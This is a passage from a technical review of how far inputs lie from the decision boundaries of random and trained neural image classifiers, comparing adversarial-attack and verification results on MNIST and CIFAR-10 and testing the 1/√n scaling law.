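The AttackBench scores, from a later version of Foolbox, suggest that the ℓ2 measurements are the most reliable. DDN, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the iterated step all scored 96% or more on the network with ordinary training, and a near-linear random network should be easier to attack. In ℓ1, EAD, one of the four attacks, scored 82% on the same network, while the best attacks scored 97%. Taking the shortest of four changes makes up for some of this, but the ℓ1 distances may still be overestimated by more than the ℓ2 distances. De Palma and colleagues used ℓ1 to compare random with trained networks.

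If an attack overestimated every distance by the same factor, the measured exponent would not change. The exponent would be wrong only if that factor changed with n. This could happen if the attacks had a fixed number of steps and needed more in higher dimensions, but it would be surprising if such errors reproduced the predicted exponent in three norms and four architectures.

### Whether one gradient step is enough

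The attacks in these experiments take many steps, so they measure the distance but don't test the explanation for it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* tests the explanation directly. Its experiments use random inputs of length √n and networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width, for a range of input dimensions and widths. Each combination has 100 random networks with 100 inputs each.

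The search moves from each input x along the gradient at x, to x + η∇φ(x), and looks for the smallest |η| that changes the label. It never recomputes the gradient, so it succeeds only if that straight line crosses the boundary. The search stops at |η| = 20.

With one hidden layer, all 10,000 inputs changed their labels once both n and the width exceeded 50. This success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cut-off of |η| = 20 allows large perturbations. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm is about 0.71, so the step can be as long as 14, which is twice the length of the input at n = 50.

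The average size of the smallest successful η is more informative. Both it and the gradient norm stayed roughly constant as n and the width grew, so their product, the length of the step, did too. The input's length grew as √n, so the step's length relative to the input's shrank roughly as 1/√n. This is the same law as before, now with the boundary found in the direction that the linear approximation predicts. The average excludes inputs for which the search found no label change. No inputs were excluded at large n and width, but for small networks the true average would be higher.

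Deeper networks behaved the same way but needed a larger n and width before every input changed its label. The theorems for deeper networks also place stronger conditions on n and the width, though they don't predict where this transition happens. One likely reason deeper networks need a larger n and width is that deeper ReLU networks give distant inputs more similar outputs. Two unrelated inputs have different labels in about 40% of wide networks with one hidden layer, but in only about 22% of those with six. So if the gradient turns too much before the step reaches the boundary, a deep network is less likely than a shallow one to have another boundary farther along the same line.

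## Random and trained networks compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2018, De Palma and colleagues ran their greedy bit-flipping search on networks trained on MNIST. In 2021, they ran ℓ1 attacks on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In both MNIST experiments, digits were farther from the boundary after training than random inputs were. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance to the boundary to about a third.

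### Digits as strings of bits

For the 2018 experiment, De Palma and colleagues turned each digit into a string of 784 bits by checking whether each pixel's grey value was above 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. They trained 400 networks to tell odd digits from even ones. The design was the same as in their experiments on random networks. After 20 passes through the training images, the networks classified an average of 98.8% of test digits correctly.

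The search started from training digits, test digits and random strings. From random strings it needed close to 4.33 flips on average, which is the theoretical value for a random network. Digits were much farther from the boundary. For 20 networks trained for 10 passes, De Palma and colleagues also separated the digits that the network got right from those it got wrong:

| Average flips to change the label | Correctly classified | Wrongly classified |
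|---|---|---|
| Training digits | 10.61 | 1.42 |
| Test digits | 10.47 | 2.30 |

In a random network, a digit and a random string have exactly the same distribution of distances, because flipping bits has the same effect as reversing the signs of first-layer weights. So before training, digits were also about 4.33 flips from the decision boundary. Training multiplied this distance by about 2.4, raising the relative ℓ1 distance from 1.1% to 2.7%.

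Wrongly classified digits were closer to the boundary than random strings were. In the training set, they were an average of 1.42 flips away. Since changing a label takes at least one flip, at least 58% of them need only one. With two classes, that flip also corrects the mistake.

After training, the distance to the decision boundary was proportional to |φ(x)| on average, as in random networks. De Palma and colleagues see the difference in distance between correctly and incorrectly classified images as a sign that distance is related to generalization. A simpler explanation is that networks tend to have low confidence when they are wrong, so |φ(x)| is small and the boundary is close.

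The outputs seem to have grown much more than the distances. De Palma and colleagues grouped digits by |φ(x)| in intervals of 2.5, compared with 0.25 for random networks. If outputs grew about tenfold while distances grew 2.4-fold, each flip must change the output about four times as much as before. For a given |φ(x)|, digits were also farther from the boundary than random strings, so the output changes more slowly around digits.

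The greedy search gives only an upper bound on the distance, and it was compared with exhaustive search only on random networks with up to 150 inputs. To explain the whole increase, the search would have to overestimate the distance from digits by a factor of 2.4 while staying accurate for random strings in the same networks. That seems unlikely, although part of the increase could be an artefact of the search.

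The introduction to the 2018 paper also states that the √(n/ln n) scaling still holds after training, but the experiment can't show this because every trained network had n = 784. A distance of 4.33 flips at that single value of n fits √(n/(2π ln n)), n/181 and a constant equally well. The paper's conclusion claims only that many flips are still necessary after training.

### Residual networks on digits and photographs

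The 2021 experiment used the residual network from the tests on random networks, with one input channel for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. The MNIST task was again to separate odd digits from even ones. For CIFAR-10, one class contained airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships, and the other contained automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training set | 15 | 25 |
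| Training accuracy | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Test accuracy | 99.4% | 82.5% |
| Distance from dataset images, compared with random networks | About the same | About half an order of magnitude smaller |
| Distance from random images, compared with random networks | Smaller | Smaller |

De Palma and colleagues attacked 20 images at a time and measured all distances in the ℓ1 norm. Their distance distributions for random images contain 5,000 distances, from 20 images on each of 250 trained networks.

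This comparison may not have used the same inputs for both kinds of network. The paper's methods description covers attacks on random networks that started from images with uniformly random pixels, but none that started from digits or photographs. Different inputs could affect the comparison because, in theory, the boundary distance is proportional to the ℓ2 norm of the input, and digits have small norms because most of their pixels are blank.

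A random linear classifier shows how much this matters. The table gives its median ℓ1 distance when pixels must stay between 0 and 1:

| Input | Typical ℓ2 norm | Median ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random image, n = 784 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| MNIST digit | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Random image, n = 3,072 | 32.0 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 29.7 | 6.3 |

So before training, a digit should be only about half as far from the boundary as a random image. If digits in trained networks are as far away as random images are in random networks, then training increased the digits' distance by a factor of about 1.8, much closer to the factor of 2.4 from the 2018 experiment. But if De Palma and colleagues did start their attacks on random networks from digits, their conclusion that training hardly changed the distance stands. Attacking random networks from digits would show which is the case.

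For CIFAR-10 the choice of baseline makes little difference. Photographs have nearly the same norm as random images, so correcting for the norm only reduces the factor from 3.2 to about 2.9.

### Why the MNIST experiments disagree about random inputs

The correction for the norm doesn't explain why random inputs stayed at the predicted distance in 2018 but moved closer to the boundary in 2021. The experiments differed in many ways:

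| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 bits | 784 grey values from 0 to 1 |
| Distance | Number of flips | ℓ1 size of a gradual change |
| Network | Fully connected, one output | Convolutional with skip connections, two outputs |
| Search | Greedy | Shortest of four attacks |
| Summary | Mean | Median |
| Baseline | Theoretical value | Measured random networks |
| Average value of a random input | 0, with bits as ±1 | 0.5 |

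The last row's agreement with 4.33 flips is weak evidence that training preserves the properties of random networks, because random inputs can produce the same distances as random weights. For a linear classifier φ(x) = w·x with any fixed weights, trained or not, the output on a random string of ±1 bits is a sum of independent terms, and this sum has standard deviation ‖w‖. Unless a few weights dominate, the sum is close to Gaussian, and dividing its absolute value by the slope ‖w‖ gives an ℓ2 distance of about |Z|, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Training can still change the number of flips by making the weights more unequal, but otherwise random strings stay at the distance predicted for random networks.

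Uniformly random pixels average 0.5, so the linear classifier's output is the sum of a shared part, equal to half the sum of the weights, and a part that varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.29‖w‖. When the weights are random, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.5‖w‖, which brings the standard deviation of the total to 0.58‖w‖. Overall brightness is a weak predictor of whether a digit is odd or even, so training might make the sum of the weights small compared with ‖w‖. The typical distance from a random image to the decision boundary would then fall by up to half.

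A trained residual network is not linear, so this is only a possible explanation. One could test it by comparing how strongly random and trained networks respond to a uniformly grey image.

### Trained networks that break the prediction

De Palma and colleagues point out that some trained networks cannot have the predicted distance. A network trained to return the last bit of its input changes its label when that one bit is flipped, however long the input is. Such a network can be perfectly accurate on new data, so good generalization does not guarantee a large distance.

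This example violates the prediction only in some norms. If the entries are ±1 and can vary continuously, moving the last entry to 0 reaches the boundary, a change of size 1 in every norm. Relative to the input's norm, this distance is 1/n in ℓ1, 1/√n in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, whereas in a random network it is about 1/√n in all three. When a network relies on fewer inputs, its boundary moves closer in ℓ1 and farther away in ℓ∞, even if the ℓ2 distance doesn't change.

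The 2018 paper argues that such networks are unlikely for noisy data like handwriting. Functions with distant boundaries are much more common among random networks, so if one of them can do the task, training should usually find a typical network. The argument depends on such a function being able to do the task, which the paper doesn't establish for real images.

The 2021 paper gives a different counterexample, in which the training data contain nearly identical inputs with different labels. A network that memorizes both labels must have a boundary between the two inputs. If they are a distance D apart, at least one is within D/2 of the boundary, in any norm.

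This counterexample probably doesn't explain the result on CIFAR-10, because it would require real photographs that are practically duplicates. The median ℓ1 distance of 6.3 in the table above averages half a grey level per value over an image's 3,072 values.

### Verified distances for MNIST digits

Verified lower bounds can show whether training moves the boundary away from digits. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured ℓ∞ distances for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. They used the first 100 training digits and the first 100 test digits, excluding those that a network misclassified. For each digit, they searched a grid from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 for the largest perturbation size at which they could prove that the label would not change, with a limit of one hour per proof attempt.

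Here are the results on test digits for six of the networks:

| Network | Test accuracy | Mean verified distance | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn | 75.7% | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| net_256x2 | 99.5% | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| net | 99.6% | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| relu_3_50 | 96.2% | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.068 | 0.003 |

These networks have ten classes, so they should be compared with a random network with ten outputs. In the linear case, that network's mean ℓ∞ distance from a typical digit to the decision boundary is about 0.006, or about 0.010 if pixels must stay between 0 and 1. The verified distances are roughly three to seven times the larger value. Because these distances are verified, a weak attack can't account for the difference. But nobody verified random networks of the same sizes on the same digits, so the comparison relies on the theory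 being accurate for these fairly narrow networks.

The increase is larger than the factor of 2.4 for bit flips, possibly because the distances are measured in different norms. A trained network's gradient may be concentrated in the middle of the image, because the ink is there. For a given ℓ2 distance, a gradient spread evenly over 200 of the 784 pixels would give an ℓ∞ distance about twice as large as one spread evenly over all of them, and a smaller ℓ1 distance.

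De Palma and colleagues (2021) suggest that larger distances are associated with lower error. The verified distances don't show this pattern. The least accurate network has the shortest mean distance, but two of the most accurate networks have the next shortest.

### Why photographs are closer to the boundary

The decrease on CIFAR-10 is more certain than any MNIST result in the same experiment, because a better attack on the trained networks could only make it larger. De Palma and colleagues suggest several causes for the decrease.

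One possible explanation for the difference between the datasets is the variety of the photographs. MNIST digits all have a black background and roughly fill the image, while the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 differ in size, angle and background. It might therefore be easier to train a network to place digits far from any boundary. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in input dimension, number of colour channels, length of training and accuracy. To isolate the effect of the background, one could paste the digits onto photographs and train again.

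Another suggestion is overfitting, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. The experiment has only one level of overfitting per dataset, so it can't separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of the different images. Training on fewer photographs, or stopping earlier, would vary the overfitting while keeping the task the same. A network can also have short distances without overfitting. On MNIST, the network called nn had the shortest mean verified distance of the 12, although it was slightly more accurate on test digits than on training digits.

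De Palma and colleagues also suggest that the networks may rely on noise-like signals, faint patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can erase. This could explain why a network classifies photographs well even though they lie close to its decision boundary. The idea overlaps with the overfitting explanation, because patterns found only in the training set would also produce a gap between training and test accuracy. Testing this idea separately would require altering the faint patterns in the training images.

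Finally, they suggest that gradient descent produces less robust networks than Bayesian training, though they did not train any networks with Bayesian methods for comparison. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with the same optimizer and learning rate, so gradient descent alone can't explain why the results differ between the datasets. It could contribute in combination with some property of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

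The grouping of the CIFAR-10 classes may also have mattered. Both groups mix animals with vehicles, and deer and horses are in different groups. A network that has to separate similar animals while treating frogs and ships as one class may need a more complicated boundary than a network that separates animals from vehicles. Repeating the experiment with different groups would be an easy way to test this.

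Random images moved closer to the boundary after training on either dataset, although they have no background, pose or correct label. So training seems to generally bring the boundary closer, at least to random images, and this effect seems weaker or absent for MNIST digits. An explanation that concerns only photographs can't account for the change in random images.

### Distances in other CIFAR-10 classifiers

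Distances are also short in newer measurements on CIFAR-10. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked two normally trained residual networks with ten classes. With a total ℓ1 change of at most 4, their strongest attack changed the label of 96.0% of correctly classified images on one network and 96.9% on the other. The same ℓ1 change would be enough to change the label of only about 70% of photographs in a random linear classifier with ten outputs.

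They then limited how much any single value could change, to see whether the attacks depended on a few large changes. With a limit of 8 grey levels, the attack on the WRN-28-10 network still succeeded for 93.0% of the images. An attack that uses the full total of 4 under this limit must change at least 128 of the 3,072 values.

These results also give a bound in ℓ2, because for any change r

‖r‖₂² ≤ ‖r‖₁ · ‖r‖∞.

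A perturbation r with ‖r‖₁ at most 4 and ‖r‖∞ at most 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.35, or 1.2% of the norm of a typical photograph. At least 93% of the correctly classified images therefore have a boundary within that distance. The predicted share is only half for a random two-class network and about 82% for a random network with ten outputs. So the distances in the trained network are shorter than predicted, but the bound doesn't show by how much.

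The network that Fawzi and colleagues measured in 2018 is a more extreme case. For a quarter of the images, the distance to the decision boundary is at most 0.023% of the image's norm. In a random ten-class network, the corresponding distance would be about 0.23%, ten times as large.

Training also seems to reverse the order of the two datasets in ℓ2. The random two-class formula gives a median distance of 0.23 for MNIST digits and 0.36 for CIFAR-10 photographs, because the larger norm of the photographs more than makes up for their higher dimension. *Lₚ-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) compares convolutional networks trained on the two datasets, using an attack that uses only the labels the network outputs. The median ℓ2 change was larger for MNIST, and the attack failed more often there with the same number of queries. Such attacks usually work less well in higher dimensions,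 which would exaggerate the distances on CIFAR-10, so the true difference between the datasets may be larger than the measured one.

### How distances vary between images

In a random two-class network, the share of images within distance r of the decision boundary should at first grow linearly in r. De Palma and colleagues tested this in trained networks in 2021 by sorting the distances from smallest to largest and fitting a straight line to the lowest quarter. For random images, the distances stayed close to the line except at the highest percentiles.

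The half-normal distribution predicts much the same shape, with distances 2% above the line at the 25th percentile, 8% at the median, 22% at the 75th and 46% at the 90th. So for random images, training changed the typical distance but roughly preserved the shape of the distribution.

For training and test images, the relation was linear only at the middle percentiles. It failed at the highest percentiles and at the lowest, where fewer images lay near the boundary than a straight line from zero would give. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the networks' confidence, since few of these images produced an output near zero. The shortage of images near the boundary is compatible with their theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the share of images there. The linear middle section doesn't confirm the prediction, because the prediction concerns small distances.

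Bosman and colleagues found a similar departure in their verified distances. For 11 of the 12 MNIST networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance is Gaussian. Under a log-normal distribution, the share of images within a given distance of the boundary falls to zero much faster than linearly as that distance shrinks. Bosman and colleagues suggest that the gradients in trained networks may be responsible, because these are often close to log-normal too, but they leave the explanation open.

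In the network relu_9_200, distances from training digits to the decision boundary have a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values has 12% of images below half the mean, compared with 31% for a half-normal distribution with the same mean. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.53 for this network and 0.76 for a half-normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues also report the mean and standard deviation for four other networks, and the ratio is between 0.41 and 0.49 for three of them. The fourth, nn, is the least accurate network, and its ratio of 0.73 is close to the half-normal value expected of a random network.

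The log-normal distribution probably isn't right very close to the boundary. The shortest verified distance for relu_9_200 is 0.003, and the next value on the grid is 0.005. Under the log-normal distribution above, the chance that any of the 95 digits has a boundary within 0.005 is about one in 70,000. Under the half-normal distribution, about four digits would be that close. Unless the verifier ran out of time on that digit, some images lie very close to the boundary, though apparently fewer than in a random network. Bosman and colleagues used a test based on the largest gap between two cumulative curves, so a few unusually close images hardly affect the result.

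The shape of the distribution can also depend on how one measures the distances. Bosman and colleagues contrast their result with work by Liu and colleagues, who used approximate verification and found roughly normal distributions for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) compares two substitutes for exact distances on 100 inputs to an MNIST network. One is approximate verification, and the other is CLEVER, which uses the steepest slopes it finds near an input to estimate the distance. CLEVER's distances differed much more from the exact ones, in both their values and their distribution.

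No reliable distribution of verified distances exists yet for CIFAR-10. The verifier used by Bosman and colleagues completed no proof attempt for 30% of the test images on a fully connected network with ordinary training, and for about 20% on two convolutional networks. They conclude that the results are too incomplete to support general statements.

Because the distributions have different shapes, comparing networks at a single distance can be misleading. At an ℓ∞ change of 0.012, the network called net keeps its label on all the training digits it classifies correctly, while relu_4_1024 does so on 93%. At 0.04, relu_4_1024 does better, with 66% against 49% for net. Scionis and colleagues found the same problem in networks built to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, 17 of these networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking when the permitted change varied. Scionis and colleagues recommend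 comparing the whole curve of how many images keep their correct label as the permitted change grows.

Some images also tend to be far from the boundary in every trained network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the digits by distance in each network, and the correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.55 for training digits and 0.39 for test digits. In independent random networks, the distances from one image are related only through its norm, which varies much less between digits than the distances do. After training, the distance therefore depends partly on the image itself, so testing more networks on the same few digits can't show how the distances vary across the whole dataset.

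## How the distance changes during training and with image size

Measuring the distance only before and after training can miss changes in between, because the boundary may move away from the images and back. Researchers have therefore measured the distance after every epoch, or pass through the training images. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each come in a single image size, so researchers have also trained networks on the same pictures at several sizes to test the 1/√n law.

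### From the first epoch to the last

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images after every epoch and averaged the distances in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They report results for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. Their abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but according to an appendix they left those results for a later version, so the paper has no results for photographs.

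Before the first weight update, the images lay very close to the boundary, as theory predicts. In a random linear classifier with ten classes, the average ℓ2 distance from a typical digit to the boundary is about 0.13, or 1.4% of the digit's norm. The average distance jumped during the first epoch, then shrank, quickly at first and more slowly later. Training and test images showed the same pattern.

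Mickisch and colleagues compare the later distances with this peak rather than with the starting value. They describe the decline after the peak as small on MNIST, so digits probably end up farther from the boundary than they started. That would agree with the bit-flip experiment and the verified distances for MNIST. The decline was steeper on Fashion-MNIST, and the net effect there is less clear.

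They conclude that training brings the boundary close to the images and that initialization does not predetermine this. That is hard to reconcile with their first measurement, since the images were already very close to the boundary before training. On MNIST at least, training seems to move the boundary away from the images and then partway back.

Part of the jump could be a measurement error. According to the paper, DeepFool linearized the class probabilities, not the raw outputs. If two outputs differ by φ, the probabilities differ by tanh(φ/2), and the first step has length sinh(|φ|)/‖∇φ‖ instead of |φ|/‖∇φ‖. The step is 18% too long for |φ| = 1 and about 15 times too long for |φ| = 5. Networks become much more confident during the first epoch, so DeepFool may have overestimated the distances after it. The later decline is more trustworthy, because growing confidence would usually make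 the measured distances longer. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the results with stronger attacks or verification.

Some evidence suggests that the distance also declines late in training on CIFAR-10. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels and tracked the share of test images whose label a small change of fixed size could flip. With ordinary training, this share began to rise after about 50 epochs, although the networks were still becoming more accurate. Stopping at the epoch with the lowest test loss slightly reduced accuracy but made the networks considerably more robust.

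### Why the boundary might drift back

Overfitting might explain why the distance falls during training. Mickisch and colleagues doubt this because the distance also fell in epochs when the test error was falling. But overfitting can also show up in the test loss, which rose in the CIFAR-10 experiment while the test error fell. This happens when a network's wrong predictions become overconfident. The share of vulnerable images tracked the test loss.

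Network size can't explain the small distances on MNIST. When Mickisch and colleagues used adversarial training, the same architectures kept larger distances, and the MNIST networks lost almost no accuracy, so they were large enough to be both accurate and robust.

Misclassified images may explain part of the decline. They were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified images, and their distance shrank further during training. The loss is large for wrong answers, so training pushes the boundary towards these images until it passes them. Most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the epoch before, so the boundary kept approaching the same images. An image that has just become correctly classified is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. This effect can't explain the whole decline, because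 the distances of correctly classified images were shrinking more generally.

The slope of the output may also increase. The usual loss does not directly penalize a steeper slope, so outputs can grow while distances shrink. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) followed a network as it learned to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart, and found that closeness to the boundary in the space of the network's internal features fell as accuracy rose. Images can therefore move away from the boundary in feature space during the same training that brings them closer to it in pixel space, if the features become more sensitive to the pixels. This is a conjecture, because no single experiment here measured both distances.

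In some simple models, gradient descent moves the boundary towards the position farthest from the training data, but very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The best place for the boundary is 0, midway between the points. After t steps of gradient descent, the boundary's offset from 0 is of order 1/ln t for almost all initial weights. Halving the offset that remains after 1,000 steps therefore takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about 10¹². The offset shrinks this slowly because it is a nearly constant number, set by the initial weights, divided by a sum of weights that grows only as ln t.

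This result helps explain why ordinary training would not reach the largest possible distance, but it doesn't explain a decline in distance. As long as the boundary lies between the two points, their distances to it add up to 2, so the average distance in this model cannot change.

### Adversarial training

Mickisch and colleagues repeated their experiment with adversarial training, replacing half the images in each batch with ones altered by PGD (projected gradient descent). This attack takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the total change within a fixed size. The distance again jumped in the first epoch. On Fashion-MNIST it then stayed high, with a slight decline that began later than in ordinary training. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average ℓ2 distance was nearly twice as large as in ordinary training.

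The attacks in this training limited the ℓ∞ size of the change, but the ℓ2 distance also increased. Misclassified images still moved closer to the boundary, so the increase came from the correctly classified ones.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinarily and adversarially trained residual networks on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training increased the ℓ2 distance to the boundary and made the boundary flatter. The training method affected the distance more than the architecture or test accuracy did, so a prediction based only on architecture and input dimension leaves out an important factor.

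### Distance to the nearest linear-region boundary

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured how far inputs are from the edge of their linear region, where a neuron of the ReLU network switches on or off. This edge differs from the decision boundary. When an input crosses the edge, the gradient jumps, but the outputs change continuously and the label usually stays the same.

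The distance to the nearest edge has an exact formula:

distance = min over neurons of |z(x) − b| / ‖∇z(x)‖

Here z(x) is the weighted sum that enters a neuron, and b is the threshold at which it switches. The formula computes the output-to-slope ratio for every neuron and takes the smallest.

In a random network with N neurons and almost no biases, each ratio has roughly the same distribution as the distance to a random linear classifier's boundary. If we treat the ratios as independent, the smallest averages about (1.25/N)·‖x‖/√n, which is 0.42/N for an input with the norm of a typical MNIST digit. Hanin and Rolnick proved a lower bound of order 1/N for random networks. They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST to 95–98% test accuracy and measured the distance from 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as the digits.

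Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, so it changed by a factor of less than four. It rose quickly at first and then fell more slowly. Real digits gave similar results. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that networks first learn general patterns, which enlarges the regions, and then memorize individual images, which shrinks them again.

The rise and fall resembles what Mickisch and colleagues found for the decision boundary, but the distance to the nearest region edge is a poor substitute for the distance to the decision boundary. In a random network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the nearest region edge is about 0.002 away from a digit, and the decision boundary is about 60 times farther. Hanin and Rolnick describe the distance to the edge as only a heuristic lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. Some edges may also matter more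 than others. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) notes a debate over whether the density of regions is a good measure of a network's complexity.

### More pixels without more information

The simplest way to vary n is to enlarge images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. This adds no new information, but it multiplies n by b² and the image's ℓ2 norm by b.

Enlarging the images can leave the relative distance to the boundary unchanged. Suppose a classifier for small images has its boundary at an ℓ2 distance Δ from x, and we apply it to large images by first averaging each b × b block. A change of ℓ2 norm r to the large image changes the block averages by at most r/b, so the boundary is now bΔ away. The norm of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the ratio of distance to norm stays the same.

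In a random network, by contrast, the absolute ℓ2 distance stays the same as b grows, and the relative distance falls by a factor of b. This is because the network has independent weights for the copies of a pixel, so it also responds to patterns that brighten one copy and darken its neighbour, which never occur in the enlarged images.

| Size of digit | n | ℓ2 norm | Median distance, random two-class network | Distance after block averaging, if 1 at the original size |
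|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 9.4 | 0.23 (2.4% of the norm) | 1 |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 18.7 | 0.23 (1.2%) | 2 |
| 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 37.5 | 0.23 (0.6%) | 4 |

Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible classifiers follow the last column. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within distance ε for a given share of images, every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for the same share, and vice versa. Having more pixels therefore doesn't make the 1/√n law unavoidable. After training, the law can hold for enlarged images only if the network stays sensitive to directions in which the images never vary.

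A linear classifier shows how this sensitivity can survive training. Each gradient step adds a combination of training images to the weights, and these images are constant within each block. The differences between the weights in a block therefore keep their random starting values. These differences account for 75% of the squared length of the initial weights for b = 2 and 98% for b = 8. The same argument applies to the first layer of a fully connected network. Removing these differences requires a change to the training, such as adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, or using adversarial training.

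### Networks trained at several image sizes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first proved that in random ReLU networks the ℓ2 norm of each output's gradient does not depend on n. The ℓ1 norm grows as √n if all the inputs are connected to the output in statistically the same way. If every pixel can change by a fixed amount ε, the output can then change by an amount proportional to ε√n. The norms of images of a given kind also grow as √n, so this gives the same 1/√n law for relative distance.

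They then tested whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs by copying pixels to make them 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide, with n from 3,072 to 196,608. For each size they trained networks with eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. They spaced out the filter weights on larger images so that each filter covered a similar part of the picture. The attack could change each value by 0.08% of its range, or about 0.2 grey levels.

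Accuracy was the same at every size. On test images, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √n, and the attack could flip the labels of a larger share of images. We would expect this increase under the 1/√n law. In a random two-class linear classifier, changing the image by this amount flips the label of about 5% of photographs at 32 pixels and about 40% at 256 pixels.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrunk from 256 × 256 pixels to smaller sizes. The larger images here contain real extra detail, but vulnerability depended on n in essentially the same way, so copied pixels were not the only cause.

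These results are good evidence that the scaling still holds after ordinary training, but they don't directly measure the exponent of the boundary distance. The gradient is taken of the loss, which is much steeper for uncertain and misclassified images, so those images dominate the average gradient. The share of flipped labels does concern the boundary, but only at one distance.

The scaling also can't be exactly the same in every norm. In a random network, the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm grows as √n. This ratio grew at a different rate in the trained networks, so if the ℓ∞ distance follows the law exactly, the ℓ2 distance does not.

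On training images, the average loss gradient became independent of n, even with ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to their initial behaviour away from the training images. But the loss gradient also shrinks when a network becomes confident, even if the boundary does not move. Testing whether the 1/√n law fails for training images would require attacking them and comparing the distances.

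Pooling makes the prediction less reliable. For random networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that averaging over blocks of *a* values divides the gradient norm by √*a*. A network that reduced its grid to one pixel by averaging alone would therefore not become more vulnerable as images grew. They trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10 at its normal size, 20 with average pooling and 20 with each of two other ways to shrink the grid. The average-pooling networks were the most robust, but their gradients were about ten times larger after training than before. The other architectures with strided convolutions, which skip positions instead of averaging, did not show this increase.

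Shafahi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MNIST with digits 28, 56 and 112 pixels wide. With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were less robust to changes of the same ℓ2 size. This effect is stronger than the 1/√n law predicts, since under that law the absolute ℓ2 distance stays the same. However, they tested only one network per size. They also adapted only the fully connected layer to the larger images, so each filter covered a smaller part of the digit, which may explain why the two experiments differ.

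Adversarial training removed the effect. When the width of the digits doubled, the ℓ2 distance at which the attack succeeded also doubled, which matches the last column of the table. On CIFAR-10, stronger PGD training weakened the growth of vulnerability with √n until it almost disappeared. Accuracy had started to fall by then, but weaker PGD training had reduced the growth with almost no loss of accuracy. The 1/√n scaling therefore need not hold even approximately after adversarial training.

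Image size also doesn't explain why photographs are closer to the boundary than digits. An MNIST digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels has 3,136 values, about as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 networks far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Random networks would give the opposite order, with the digits closer to the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater complexity of photographs, whose neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated.

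### Directions that help to separate the classes

In a random network, the gradient at an image is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the image. Training could change this by making the network sensitive only to features that help separate the classes. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) tested this by restricting DeepFool to chosen sets of directions.

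They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions. The label depended on one direction, and the other 99 contained only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 points, and it classified all test points correctly. These are the median ℓ2 distances to its boundary:

| Permitted directions | Median distance |
|---|---|
| The direction that determines the label | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
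| A random three-dimensional subspace | 27.9 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102 |

In a random linear classifier, the first two rows would be in the opposite order. The distance in the 99 noise directions would be almost the same as the shortest distance overall, and the distance along the one useful direction would typically be more than ten times that. Training had therefore concentrated the network's sensitivity in the useful direction. Some sensitivity to noise remained, as it did in a linear classifier trained on the same data, because a finite sample always contains chance correlations between noise and labels.

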